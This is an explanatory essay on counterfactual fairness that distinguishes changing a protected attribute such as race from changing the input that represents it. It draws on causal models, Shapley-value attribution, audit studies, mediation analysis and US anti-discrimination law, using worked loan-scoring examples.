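# Separating a protected attribute from the input that represents it in counterfactual fairness analysis

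## Two ways to ask whether race or sex changed a decision

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for decisions about people, such as whom to hire, admit to a university or lend money to. A decision meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, named the standard and defined it mathematically, with decisions by software in mind. Courts and social scientists ask much the same question about human employers and lenders.

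Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application, and she asks whether it would have approved her if she had been of another race. For simplicity, assume the application form has a field for race.

One way to answer her is to resubmit the application with a different race entered and everything else unchanged, including her income, address, job and credit history. If the bank now approves the loan, the entry made the difference.

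But she may have been asking what the bank would have decided had she been of another race from birth. She might then have grown up in another part of the city, gone to another school and ended up in a different job at a different salary, so her application would differ in many fields. A bank that ignores the race field will treat the resubmitted form the same as the original, but it may still treat her differently had she lived that other life, because it looks at her address and salary.

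Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) illustrate the same choice with an invented example in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*. A program gives a 27-year-old non-white man with an income of 65,000 a 60 per cent chance of a loan. To check whether the figure would be the same if he were a woman, an analyst could replace "m" with "f" and run the program again. They object that gender affects job opportunities, so his female counterpart would probably not have the same income.

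### Giving the attribute and the input a variable each

Many analysts separate the two questions by using two variables. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic of a person, such as race or sex, on which certain decisions may not be based. The representing input, R, is whatever the decision-maker receives that stands for the attribute. In the loan case, R is the form field. In other cases it may be a name, a photograph, or a human decision-maker's perception.

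For every feature that a program uses, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write one symbol for the true feature of the object and another for the corresponding number entered into the algorithm. The two normally have the same value, but separate symbols let an analyst describe a case in which they differ, such as a form that lists the wrong race.

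A small graph shows how A and R fit into the loan case. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
A ───► R ───► Ŷ
│             ▲
└────► X ─────┘
       ▲
       U
```

Here X stands for the applicant's address, job and income, Ŷ is the bank's decision, and U collects the background factors that also shape her life but that nothing else in the graph affects. The graph becomes a structural causal model once each arrow has an equation behind it. Such a model is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others:

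$$R = A, \qquad X = f_X(A, U), \qquad \hat{Y} = f_{\hat{Y}}(R, X)$$

In words, the form records the applicant's race correctly, her race and background together determine her circumstances, and the bank decides from what is on the form. The bank also learns X from the form, so strictly X needs a second variable too, which the graph omits.

An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable to a value from outside the model, regardless of its usual causes. To carry out do(R = r′), the analyst replaces the equation R = A with R = r′ and recomputes whatever depends on R. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, describe this as the change percolating through the model.

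How far a change spreads depends on which variable is changed. After do(R = r′), A and X keep their values because no arrow leads from R to either of them, so only the decision can change. This is an input-level test. After do(A = a′), the form field changes, and the address, job and income may change too. These are downstream variables, meaning that the attribute influences them directly or through other variables. An attribute-level test changes A and lets the downstream variables change with it.

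### The formal definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, whatever the observed values a and x may be,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

for every y and every value a′ that A can take. Symbol by symbol:

- A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value of it, and a′ is another value.
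- X is everything else that the data contain about the person, and x is what they actually contain.
- U is the set of background factors, which nobody observes directly.
- Ŷ is the prediction or decision, and y is one value it could take. (Y without the hat is the thing predicted, for instance whether a borrower defaults.)
- The subscript A ← a′ marks an intervention. It means the same as do(A = a′).
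- The vertical bar means "given that". On both sides the analyst starts from the facts about the actual person.
- P is a probability. The definition needs one because the facts about a person rarely pin down U exactly.

The left side describes the decision about the person as she is, and the right side describes the decision about her after a change of race. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) gives an informal version, in which the prediction for this person would be the same if her protected attribute had been different, "given what we know about them".

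The condition X = x stands on both sides, but the analyst uses x only as evidence about U, so address and salary are not held fixed when race changes. The calculation has three steps. In abduction, the analyst infers the value of U, or the probability of each possible value, from x and a. In action, the analyst replaces the equation for A with A = a′. In prediction, the analyst runs the other equations again with the U from the abduction step.

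Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with the toy equation X = A + U. An analyst who observes x and a infers that U = x − a. Setting A to a′ leaves U unchanged but changes X to a′ + x − a. A predictor that multiplies U by a constant λ therefore gives the same output and is counterfactually fair. A predictor that multiplies X by λ fails, even though it does not use A, because its output changes by λ(a′ − a).

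The definition tests the effect of "changing A while holding things which are not causally dependent on A constant". It lets variables downstream of A change because they can carry the effects of past injustice. The model contains A, X and U, but not R. A predictor that uses race takes A itself as its input, so the person's race and the entry on the form are a single variable in the model.

With R back in the toy example, the predictor that uses U has to compute U from the form as X − R, so changing R alone changes its output. The predictor that uses only X does not react to R. An input-level test therefore passes the predictor that uses only X and fails the one that uses U, the opposite of the results under Kusner and colleagues' definition.

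The definition also applies to each individual. A looser rule would require only that the approval rate be the same if everyone had A = a as if everyone had A = a′. Kusner and colleagues reject that rule because a predictor could satisfy it while strongly disfavouring half the individuals and strongly favouring the other half.

Some papers use "counterfactual fairness" to mean something other than this formula. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) uses the term for a definition that changes the attribute but holds the other direct causes of the outcome at their observed values. In its recruitment example, changing the applicant's gender may change her given name but not her education, because education directly affects job performance. Ceragioli and Primiero change the attribute and then run the program without the downstream variables instead of recomputing them. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals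 in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out more generally that applying the idea first requires choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

That choice can determine whether a practice counts as fair. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) describes an insurer that predicts accident rates partly from people's ability to drive. A severe visual impairment is a disability, and therefore a protected attribute, and it affects driving. Without the impairment, the person would drive better and the prediction would change, so the insurer fails Kusner and colleagues' test, although its practice seems intuitively fair.

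### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two categories of discrimination, and both affect what a test should detect. The Supreme Court set them out in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) for Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, such as an employer rejecting an applicant because she is Black.

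A policy has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a minority group, even though nobody intended it to discriminate. An employer can defend the policy as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but still loses if it refuses an available alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

The facts of *Ricci* involve both. In 2003 the city of New Haven held promotion exams for firefighters, and the ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that doing so because of the high scorers' race was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

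Neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact matches either test exactly. Disparate impact concerns groups, while both tests concern a decision about one person. According to the law blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a lender that adopts a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race commits disparate treatment under the federal credit statute. Changing the race field on a form would not reveal this.

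The law on disparate impact that applies to the loan applicant has changed recently. Courts and agencies had applied the theory to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* In April 2025, an executive order directed all federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of the theory (Federal Register, 2025). On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under the Act, removed the "effects test" from that regulation and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives July 21 as the effective date. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) reached the same view of the Act in June.

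Two organizations sued over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state law, so the applicant's possible claims may depend on whether she wanted a mortgage and where she lives.

The Supreme Court has described a test for disparate treatment under Title VII that sounds much like a counterfactual test. In a 2020 decision that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Court tells judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It is unclear from those words alone whether judges should change the applicant's sex or the employer's information about it.

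### An experiment that changed only the name

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés and varied the names on them. This famous experiment changed the information employers received. It was an audit study, in which researchers send decision-makers matched cases that differ in a cue to race, sex or another attribute.

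Between July 2001 and May 2002, the economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognize them as African-American names. They preferred names to other cues, such as membership of a minority organization, because they thought membership would convey more than race.

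Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. A random draw gave one résumé in each pair a white-sounding name and the other an African-American-sounding one. The résumés in a pair were not copies of each other, but randomization made the two name groups similar on average across the whole sample. In each group, 72 per cent of the applicants had a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years for the white-sounding names and 7.83 for the others.

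The outcome was whether the employer called or e-mailed to offer an interview.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white-sounding names | Callbacks, African-American-sounding names | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,870 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 1.50 |
| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% | 1.49 |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% | 1.50 |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 1.37 |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 1.61 |

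Résumés with white-sounding names thus received about 50 per cent more callbacks, an advantage that Bertrand and Mullainathan equate with about eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for applicants with white-sounding names. For the others it raised the rate by 0.51 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. They also considered whether employers had read the names as signs of social class. Using data on the education of mothers who gave their children these names, they found little relationship between social background and a name's callback rate.

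In the notation above, the name is R. The experimenters assigned it at random, and it had no effect on the schooling or work history printed below it. The résumé described no real person whose race could have been different. As Bertrand and Mullainathan write, "we are not assigning race but only race-specific names". Kusner and colleagues treat race as a bundle of many things and interpret such experiments as interventions on one of them, "race perception". Using names also limits how widely the figures apply, since many African-Americans do not have a name that an employer would recognize as African-American.

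## The case for changing only the system's input

Bertrand and Mullainathan had to invent job applicants and wait for employers to respond. When a computer program makes the decision, an analyst can change one field on a real application and run the program again. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) draws a similar contrast in law, where proving that a human employer considered race or gender may be a "formidable" problem, but finding out whether an algorithm used them "should be more straightforward".

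An input-level test also requires less knowledge than an attribute-level test, because the analyst needs only the program and an application. To work out what the bank would have decided if the applicant had been of another race from birth, the analyst also needs equations for how race affects careers and housing, and people will dispute those equations. The bank also controls what its program does with the race field, but it usually has much less control over how the applicant got her job and address.

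### A loan decided by a formula

Suppose that the bank gives each applicant a score and approves the loan if the score is at least 60:

$$S = 40 + 5J + 3Z - 4R$$

J is the applicant's job grade, Z is a rating of her neighbourhood, and R is her race as entered on the form, coded 0 or 1. Outside the bank, the following equations hold:

$$J = U_J - A, \qquad Z = U_Z - 2A, \qquad R = A$$

U_J and U_Z stand for everything else that affects a person's job and neighbourhood. In this invented world, being in group 1 lowers a person's job grade by one and their neighbourhood rating by two points.

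An applicant with A = 1 and U_J = U_Z = 4 has a job grade of 3, a neighbourhood rating of 2, and a score of 40 + 15 + 6 − 4 = 57.

| | R | J | Z | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application as submitted | 1 | 3 | 2 | 57 | declined |
| After do(R = 0) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 61 | approved |
| After do(A = 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 72 | approved |

The gap between 57 and 72 is 15 points. Of these, 4 come from the form field, 5 from the job (one grade at 5 points) and 6 from the address (two rating points at 3 points each). Statisticians call the part of an effect that travels along a chosen route a path-specific effect. The parts add up to the full gap here because the score is a sum. The yes-or-no decision can't be divided in the same way, since any one of the three changes alone would lift her score above 60.

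Now suppose that the bank switches to a race-blind rule:

$$S = 37 + 5J + 3Z$$

The same applicant scores 58, and the bank declines her. Changing R leaves her score at 58, but changing A raises it to 69, and the bank approves her. The race-blind rule therefore passes the input-level test and fails the attribute-level test. The 11-point gap comes entirely from her job and address.

The original rule contains a deduction for race and the race-blind rule does not. An input-level test detects exactly this difference, and its result does not depend on the equations for J and Z. Suppose a critic argues that being in group 1 lowers the neighbourhood rating by only one point, not two. The applicant's actual rating is still 2, so the analyst now infers that U_Z is 3. Under the original rule, the score after do(A = 0) is now 69 instead of 72, but the score after do(R = 0) is still 61.

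### Why the test needs no model of society

Janzing and colleagues prove this independence in general, using their separate symbols for true features and inputs. The true features are X̃₁, …, X̃ₙ, the inputs are X₁, …, Xₙ, and the output is Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ). In the loan example, A is the true feature, R is the input that represents it, and Y is the score. Normally each input is a copy of its feature, so X_j = X̃_j.

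An analyst picks a set T of inputs and fixes them at chosen values x_T. The intervention do(X_T = x_T) replaces the equation X_j = X̃_j with a constant for every input in T, which cuts the copy off from the original. Inputs affect the output and nothing else, so the true features stay as they were. The inputs outside T, written X_rest, are still copies of their features. They therefore keep the joint distribution that they had before:

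$$P(X_{rest} = x_{rest} \mid do(X_T = x_T)) = P(X_{rest} = x_{rest})$$

To find the average output after the intervention, the analyst weights each possible output by these probabilities:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \sum_{x_{rest}} f(x_T, x_{rest})\, P(X_{rest} = x_{rest}) = E[f(x_T, X_{rest})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation, an average over the other inputs as they occur in the whole population. To compute it, an analyst can overwrite the inputs in T on every application on record, run the program and average the results. If T contains all the inputs, there is nothing left to average, as when the analyst resubmits the applicant's form with R = 0, J = 3 and Z = 2 and gets 61.

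Merely observing that X_T = x_T leads to a different average:

$$E[Y \mid X_T = x_T] = \sum_{x_{rest}} f(x_T, x_{rest})\, P(X_{rest} = x_{rest} \mid X_T = x_T)$$

The weights now come only from people who actually have the values x_T, and those people may differ from everyone else in other ways. To see how much this matters, assume that half of the bank's applicants are in each group and that U_J and U_Z average 4 in both groups.

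| | Original rule | Race-blind rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score after do(R = 0) | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| Average score after do(R = 1) | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Average score of applicants with R = 0 | 72 | 69 |
| Average score of applicants with R = 1 | 57 | 58 |

Changing only R for every applicant produces a difference of 4 points under the original rule and none under the race-blind rule. Comparing the applicants as they are produces differences of 15 points under the original rule and 11 under the race-blind rule, because the groups also differ in jobs and neighbourhoods.

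The derivation does not depend on why those differences exist. Race might affect where people live, or a third factor might affect both the make-up of the groups and their addresses. Either way, P(X_rest) describes the applications on record, and the intervention does not change it. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output.

Janzing and colleagues derived the result to settle a question about SHAP, a software package that divides a program's output among its inputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. The rule adds inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages the changes over all possible orders. Until SHAP adds an input, it must fill that input's place with other people's values. SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, chose in theory to draw these values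 from the conditional distribution, but used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal distribution is the right choice.

Their simplest example is a program with two inputs that agree in every record. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program returns the first input and ignores the second. For a person with two 1s, the output is 1, one half above the average. The conditional version credits each input with a quarter, because anyone who knows the second input also knows the first. The marginal version credits the first input with the full half and the second with nothing.

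Janzing and colleagues also compared the versions on linear models, where they could read each input's contribution off its coefficient. The marginal version was more accurate in tests on simulated data and a public set of smartphone motion recordings. However, a contribution read off a coefficient is itself an input-level quantity, so the experiments show which version measures that quantity better but not whether it is the right one to measure.

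### Measuring the influence of an input

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) had already used the same kind of intervention to look for discrimination. In its example, a moving company screens job applicants with a program whose inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The men can lift more on average, so hiring correlates with both inputs. Which input the program uses matters legally, because the company might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

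The program approves 20 per cent of the women. An analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number of women approved stays the same. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, the hiring of women rises by 20 per cent. Lifting ability therefore influences women's results more than gender does, even though the two are strongly correlated.

Datta and colleagues define the influence of input i as

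$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

Q is the quantity the analyst wants to explain, such as the share of women approved or the difference in approval rates between two groups. X is the actual inputs, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same inputs with the i-th replaced by an independent random draw from that input's distribution. This U is unrelated to the background factors in the loan example. The analyst must be able to set all the inputs and see all the outputs, but does not need to know how the program works inside.

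To test the measure, Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on two datasets. One task was to predict income from US census data, and the other was to predict whether young people in a national survey had been arrested. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without it. The influence figures below give the probability that randomly replacing the gender entry changes a person's classification.

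| Classifier and task | Correlation of outcome with gender: input included | Input left out | Influence of gender: input included | Input left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, income | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, income | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, arrests | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |
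| Decision tree, income | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Decision tree, arrests | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Random forest, income | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Random forest, arrests | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 | 0 |

Leaving gender out barely changed the correlations, and two of them rose slightly. An analyst could not have told from the correlations alone which classifiers received gender. The zeros are true by definition, since a program cannot react to an input it does not have. But a zero does not rule out a correlation between outcomes and gender, which the classifiers without gender still produced. Datta and colleagues warn that withholding a protected attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination, since other inputs may act as proxies for it.

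In another experiment, they built discrimination into the data by assigning people to ZIP codes at random and giving everyone in the protected group a negative result in some of them. As the share of discriminatory ZIP codes grew, the measured influence of gender on the income predictions rose almost linearly.

The method can also explain a decision about one person. A 23-year-old man from Vietnam reported capital gains of more than $14,000, yet the income classifier put him in the low-income class. The most influential inputs were his marital status, relationship and education, rather than the ethnicity or country of origin he might have suspected. The arrest classifier predicted an arrest history for a Black man born in 1984 who had no history of smoking or drug use. For him, the most influential inputs were race, year of birth and gender.

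Changing one input at a time can miss an input that the program uses. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only people who are both old and rich. Changing either input alone makes no difference for someone young and poor. In the income data, more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated had no single input whose change would affect their result. Similarly, if a loan applicant scores 50 under the original rule, changing R raises her score to 54 and the bank still declines her, although the rule deducts points for race. It is therefore better to test the score, if the analyst can see it, or to repeat the test on many applications.

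König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, underline the symbol for a model's input to distinguish it from the real-world variable it represents. In their example, a model uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity, which is associated with zip code. Ethnicity has no importance under a measure that alters only the model's inputs, but it does under a measure of how much information ethnicity carries about the prediction. Neither measure shows which input that information comes through, so König and colleagues divide the importance of ethnicity among the inputs that carry it. Their method does not require a causal graph, and its results describe how information enters the model, not what would happen if someone's ethnicity changed.

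### When the form always agrees with the person

So far the analyst has been able to run the bank's program. Suppose instead that the bank hands over only its past files, each with the applicant's A, R, J, Z and final score. In every file, R equals A. The following rules all fit the files perfectly:

| Rule | Our applicant's score in the files | Her score if R alone becomes 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
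| 40 + 5J + 3Z − 4R | 57 | 61 |
| 40 + 5J + 3Z − 4A | 57 | 57 |
| 40 + 5J + 3Z − 2R − 2A | 57 | 59 |

The second rule might describe a bank where the program ignores the race field but a clerk who meets the applicants takes off 4 points by hand. More files of the same kind would not help, because none would have A = 1 and R = 0. Statisticians say that positivity fails, meaning that a combination of values needed to answer the question has probability zero.

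The analyst can solve the problem by running the program on the missing combination. Submitting R = 0 with J = 3 and Z = 2 gives 61 whether or not the program contains the deduction. Submitting R = 1 with the same J and Z gives 57 if the program makes the deduction and 61 if the clerk does. The program receives information about the applicant only through its inputs, so any difference between the two runs must come from R.

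Medical statisticians face the same problem when they want to separate the effects of two ingredients that always come together. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) use the example of cigarettes in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. Let A be smoking, N exposure to nicotine, and O exposure to everything else in a cigarette. In a trial of giving up smoking, N and O both equal A, since smokers get both and the others get neither. Researchers want to predict how many heart attacks would occur if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes (N = 0 and O = 1), a combination that nobody in the trial had.

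The trial can still yield an answer under strong assumptions. Let M be high blood pressure and Y a heart attack. Nicotine must affect heart attacks only through blood pressure, the other ingredients must not affect blood pressure, and no unmeasured factor may affect both blood pressure and heart attacks. Then, with M = 1 for people who have high blood pressure and M = 0 for the others,

$$E[Y(n=0, o=1)] = P(M=1 \mid A=0)\, E[Y \mid A=1, M=1] + P(M=0 \mid A=0)\, E[Y \mid A=1, M=0]$$

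The formula averages the heart-attack rates of smokers with and without high blood pressure, weighting each rate by the share of people who gave up smoking in that blood-pressure group. Each term on the right comes from people who were in the trial.

Robins and colleagues note that it is enough to find one suitable component. The graph of the loan case has the structure they require, because R equals A in the files, R does not affect J or Z, and A affects the score only through R, J and Z. An analyst can estimate what group 1's average score would be if only their forms changed by taking group 0's average score at each combination of job grade and neighbourhood and weighting it by how common that combination is in group 1. With the averages assumed earlier, the result is 61, provided that group 0 includes people with the relevant jobs and neighbourhoods.

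But if the clerk makes the deduction, the same calculation still gives 61, even though changing the forms would leave the average at 57. The calculation is correct only if A affects the score solely through the forms, which cannot be confirmed from the files. Robins and colleagues also prove that the method fails if both components directly affect the same variable. For example, both would affect an interview rating if the interviewer had read the form and met the applicant.

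They add that nicotine-free cigarettes would let researchers test the prediction in a real trial. An analyst can run the corresponding trial on a loan program immediately.

Robins and colleagues also apply their reasoning to employment law. They cite a 1996 appeals-court opinion in which the court asks how the employer would have treated an employee of a different race if "everything else had been the same". They interpret this question as being about the effect of race that does not pass through permitted criteria such as qualifications. If job and neighbourhood are the permitted criteria in the loan case, that effect is 4 points, the same as in the input-level test.

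Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, extend the method to gender. One algebra question on the SAT, the American college admissions test, was about basketball, and about 27 per cent more boys than girls answered it correctly. Suk and Lyu ask how a girl would have done with a different exposure to male-dominated sports, rather than how she would have done had she been a boy, a question they consider ambiguous. A teacher could change that exposure with a short lesson on the rules of basketball.

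Their model assumes that exposure always matches gender, so every boy has high exposure and every girl has low exposure. They think this was probably true in the 1980s. They also assume that no other irrelevant difference between boys and girls affected the answers. The resulting formula compares boys and girls of equal ability, as an ordinary analysis of gender would, and only these assumptions justify attributing the difference to exposure to sport. Some girls surely followed basketball in the 1980s, so the first assumption is doubtful. The method suits the race field on a form much better, because the field exists to record the applicant's race and an analyst can change it separately from the race itself.

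### Applications that describe nobody

A drawback of changing an input separately is that the altered application may describe a person who does not exist. For example, if a man's recorded sex is changed to female, the application may describe a woman who has been treated for prostate cancer. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), software that fills in inputs from the whole population, as the marginal version of SHAP does, often creates combinations "that could never occur in reality".

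In the loan case, do(R = 0) produces a group 0 applicant with a job grade of 3 and a neighbourhood rating of 2. Such people may well exist, but if the city is so segregated that nobody in group 0 lives in a neighbourhood rated 2, there are no past applications like this one. A simple formula still either deducts 4 points or doesn't, but the output of a program that learned its rule from past applications may be close to arbitrary.

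The output is still a true record of what the program does with that application, but the bank will never receive such an application, so the result may reveal little about how the program treats real people. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a model that makes perfect predictions on all realistic inputs and behaves differently elsewhere. The Shapley values for such a model may be badly misleading. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who altered models that relied solely on sensitive features such as race. The altered models behaved as before on realistic inputs but differently on unrealistic ones, and the Shapley values then showed no contribution from the sensitive features. A dishonest lender could use the same trick against an input-level test if its program could recognize the altered applications.

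Researchers disagree about how much unrealistic inputs matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing and colleagues, who recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for risk management. These three object that unrealistic inputs can make strongly correlated features look implausibly important. The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. The interventional version helps explain how a program works, while the conditional version helps explain what a feature reveals about the program's predictions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats unrealistic inputs as a drawback for the second purpose, and reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, use the marginal (interventional) method by default. That default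 is appropriate for checking whether a bank's program uses the race field.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise. They keep the intervention but average only over realistic inputs, a set that they call 𝒵:

$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}]$$

In practice, a second program has to identify realistic inputs. The restriction prevents Slack and colleagues' trick because the first program's behaviour outside 𝒵 is ignored. The restriction works well when the altered application resembles some real ones, as it would in a city where both groups live in every kind of neighbourhood.

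Keeping only realistic combinations of inputs does not help an analyst find out which input a program uses when two inputs agree in every real case. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the two inputs are always both 0 or both 1 in realistic cases, and the program ignores the second. If the analyst sets the second input to 1 and keeps only realistic combinations, the first must also be 1, so the output changes as though the program used the second. The analyst can distinguish the two inputs' effects only by running the program on unrealistic combinations. The same is true of race and neighbourhood in a completely segregated city.

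## Perceived race or sex as the cause

When a loan officer makes the decision instead of a program, the input that represents race is the officer's perception of the applicant's race, not a data field that an analyst can overwrite. Some statisticians prefer to study perceived race or sex anyway, because they doubt that race and sex can be causes. Paul Holland expressed this doubt in 1986 with the slogan "no causation without manipulation".

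Holland worked within an approach that defines the effect of a treatment on person i as

$$\delta_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Y_i(1) is person i's outcome with the treatment, and Y_i(0) is the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both. If the treatment is a drug, the unobserved outcome still has a clear meaning, because the same patient could have received a placebo. Holland thought that no experiment could assign a race to a person in this way, which would leave the unobserved outcome, and therefore the effect, without a meaning.

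### Could anyone assign a race?

Holland accepted a variable as a cause if it could be the treatment in some experiment, even one that ethics or practical obstacles would prevent, so his point was not merely that such an experiment is impractical. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives the example of smoking. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear enough what the experiment would look like.

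A deeper worry is that changing a person's race would make them a different person. Holland wrote that because he was White, it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black. In *Is race a cause?*, Marcellesi (2013) reconstructs the argument. If race is a necessary property of a person, nobody could have been of another race. Statements that begin "had she been white" then have no informative truth value, so race has no defined effect on any individual. If every cause must have a defined effect on individuals, race is not a cause.

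Marcellesi rejects the last step because it excludes too much. A child's achievement in primary school plainly affects which secondary schools admit her, but Holland also denied that it could be a cause of her choice among them, since he found it hard to imagine achievement as a treatment.

Marcellesi also denies that race is a necessary property, and describes an experiment that would assign it. If race depends on biological and environmental factors, including social ones, researchers could randomly assign both sets of factors to embryos thirty days after conception, using genetic engineering and swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it would break no law of nature. Marcellesi acknowledges that it would not assign race if a person's race depends on who their biological parents are.

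Weinberger thinks that what matters is whether race can vary while a person's other properties stay the same, and that the debate about personal identity misses this point. Random assignment in a drug trial makes the two groups alike except for the drug, so a difference in recovery shows that the drug worked rather than that healthier people took it. If changing someone's group changed everything else about them, nobody could distinguish what group membership causes from what it merely indicates.

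Another problem is that the embryo experiment is only one of many ways to change race. Suppose a rejected job candidate wants to know whether the employer discriminated against her. Weinberger notes that an intervention in the womb would have changed her life so much that she would probably never have applied for the job. Researchers could instead change her appearance, how people in a particular setting see her, or whether her society has racial disparities. These changes would have different consequences, so "the effect of race" does not refer to a single quantity until someone specifies the change.

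### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who devised the do(·) notation, argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, even if no one can manipulate it. By this definition, sex is a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended the same conclusion in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*.

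Pearl also addresses the problem that a variable can be changed in many ways. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality, because different methods of losing weight may lead to different death rates even at the same final weight. Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) stands for the smallest change that would set obesity to x, not for any method of making that change. Everything else is left intact, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. Dieting and exercise have other effects, and an analyst who wants to include them can calculate the effect of do(diet = z) instead.

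He compares obesity to air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, but people can still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

This is a good reply to the claim that every cause must be manipulable, but it helps less with the rejected candidate's question. Pressure can be defined without saying how anyone changes it, as the rate at which the gas transfers momentum to a wall. Race has no comparable definition that everyone accepts, so two analysts could both write do(A = a′) and calculate different things, one starting from the applicant's birth and the other from her meeting with the loan officer.

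### Perception as the treatment

American law usually forbids decisions made "because of" or "on account of" a trait such as race or sex. Greiner (2007) notes in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* that this wording suggests a causal inquiry is necessary. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), Greiner, a legal scholar, and the statistician Donald Rubin propose studying the effect of the decision-maker's perception of the trait instead of the trait itself, so that researchers can conduct this inquiry without assigning anyone a race.

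In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests defining the moment of treatment as when the decision-maker first perceives a person's race or sex. An analyst may hold fixed whatever happened before that moment as background, but should let later events change because they may be effects of the perception.

To see how the rule applies to the loan applicant's job and address, suppose that an officer interviews each applicant and first perceives their race when they walk in. The officer gives the interview a mark, I, and calculates a score:

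$$S = 40 + 5J + 3Z + I - 4R, \qquad I = U_I - 3R$$

J and Z are still the applicant's job grade and neighbourhood rating, but R is now the race the officer perceives. U_I is how well the applicant actually performs in the interview. The officer deducts 4 points from anyone they perceive as belonging to group 1, and also marks that person's interview 3 points too low.

An applicant with J = 3, Z = 2 and U_I = 5 receives an interview mark of 2 and a score of 59, one point short of a loan. If the officer had perceived her as a member of group 0, her job and neighbourhood would have been the same, because both precede the interview, but her interview mark would have been 5 and her score 66. The officer's perception therefore lowered her score by 7 points.

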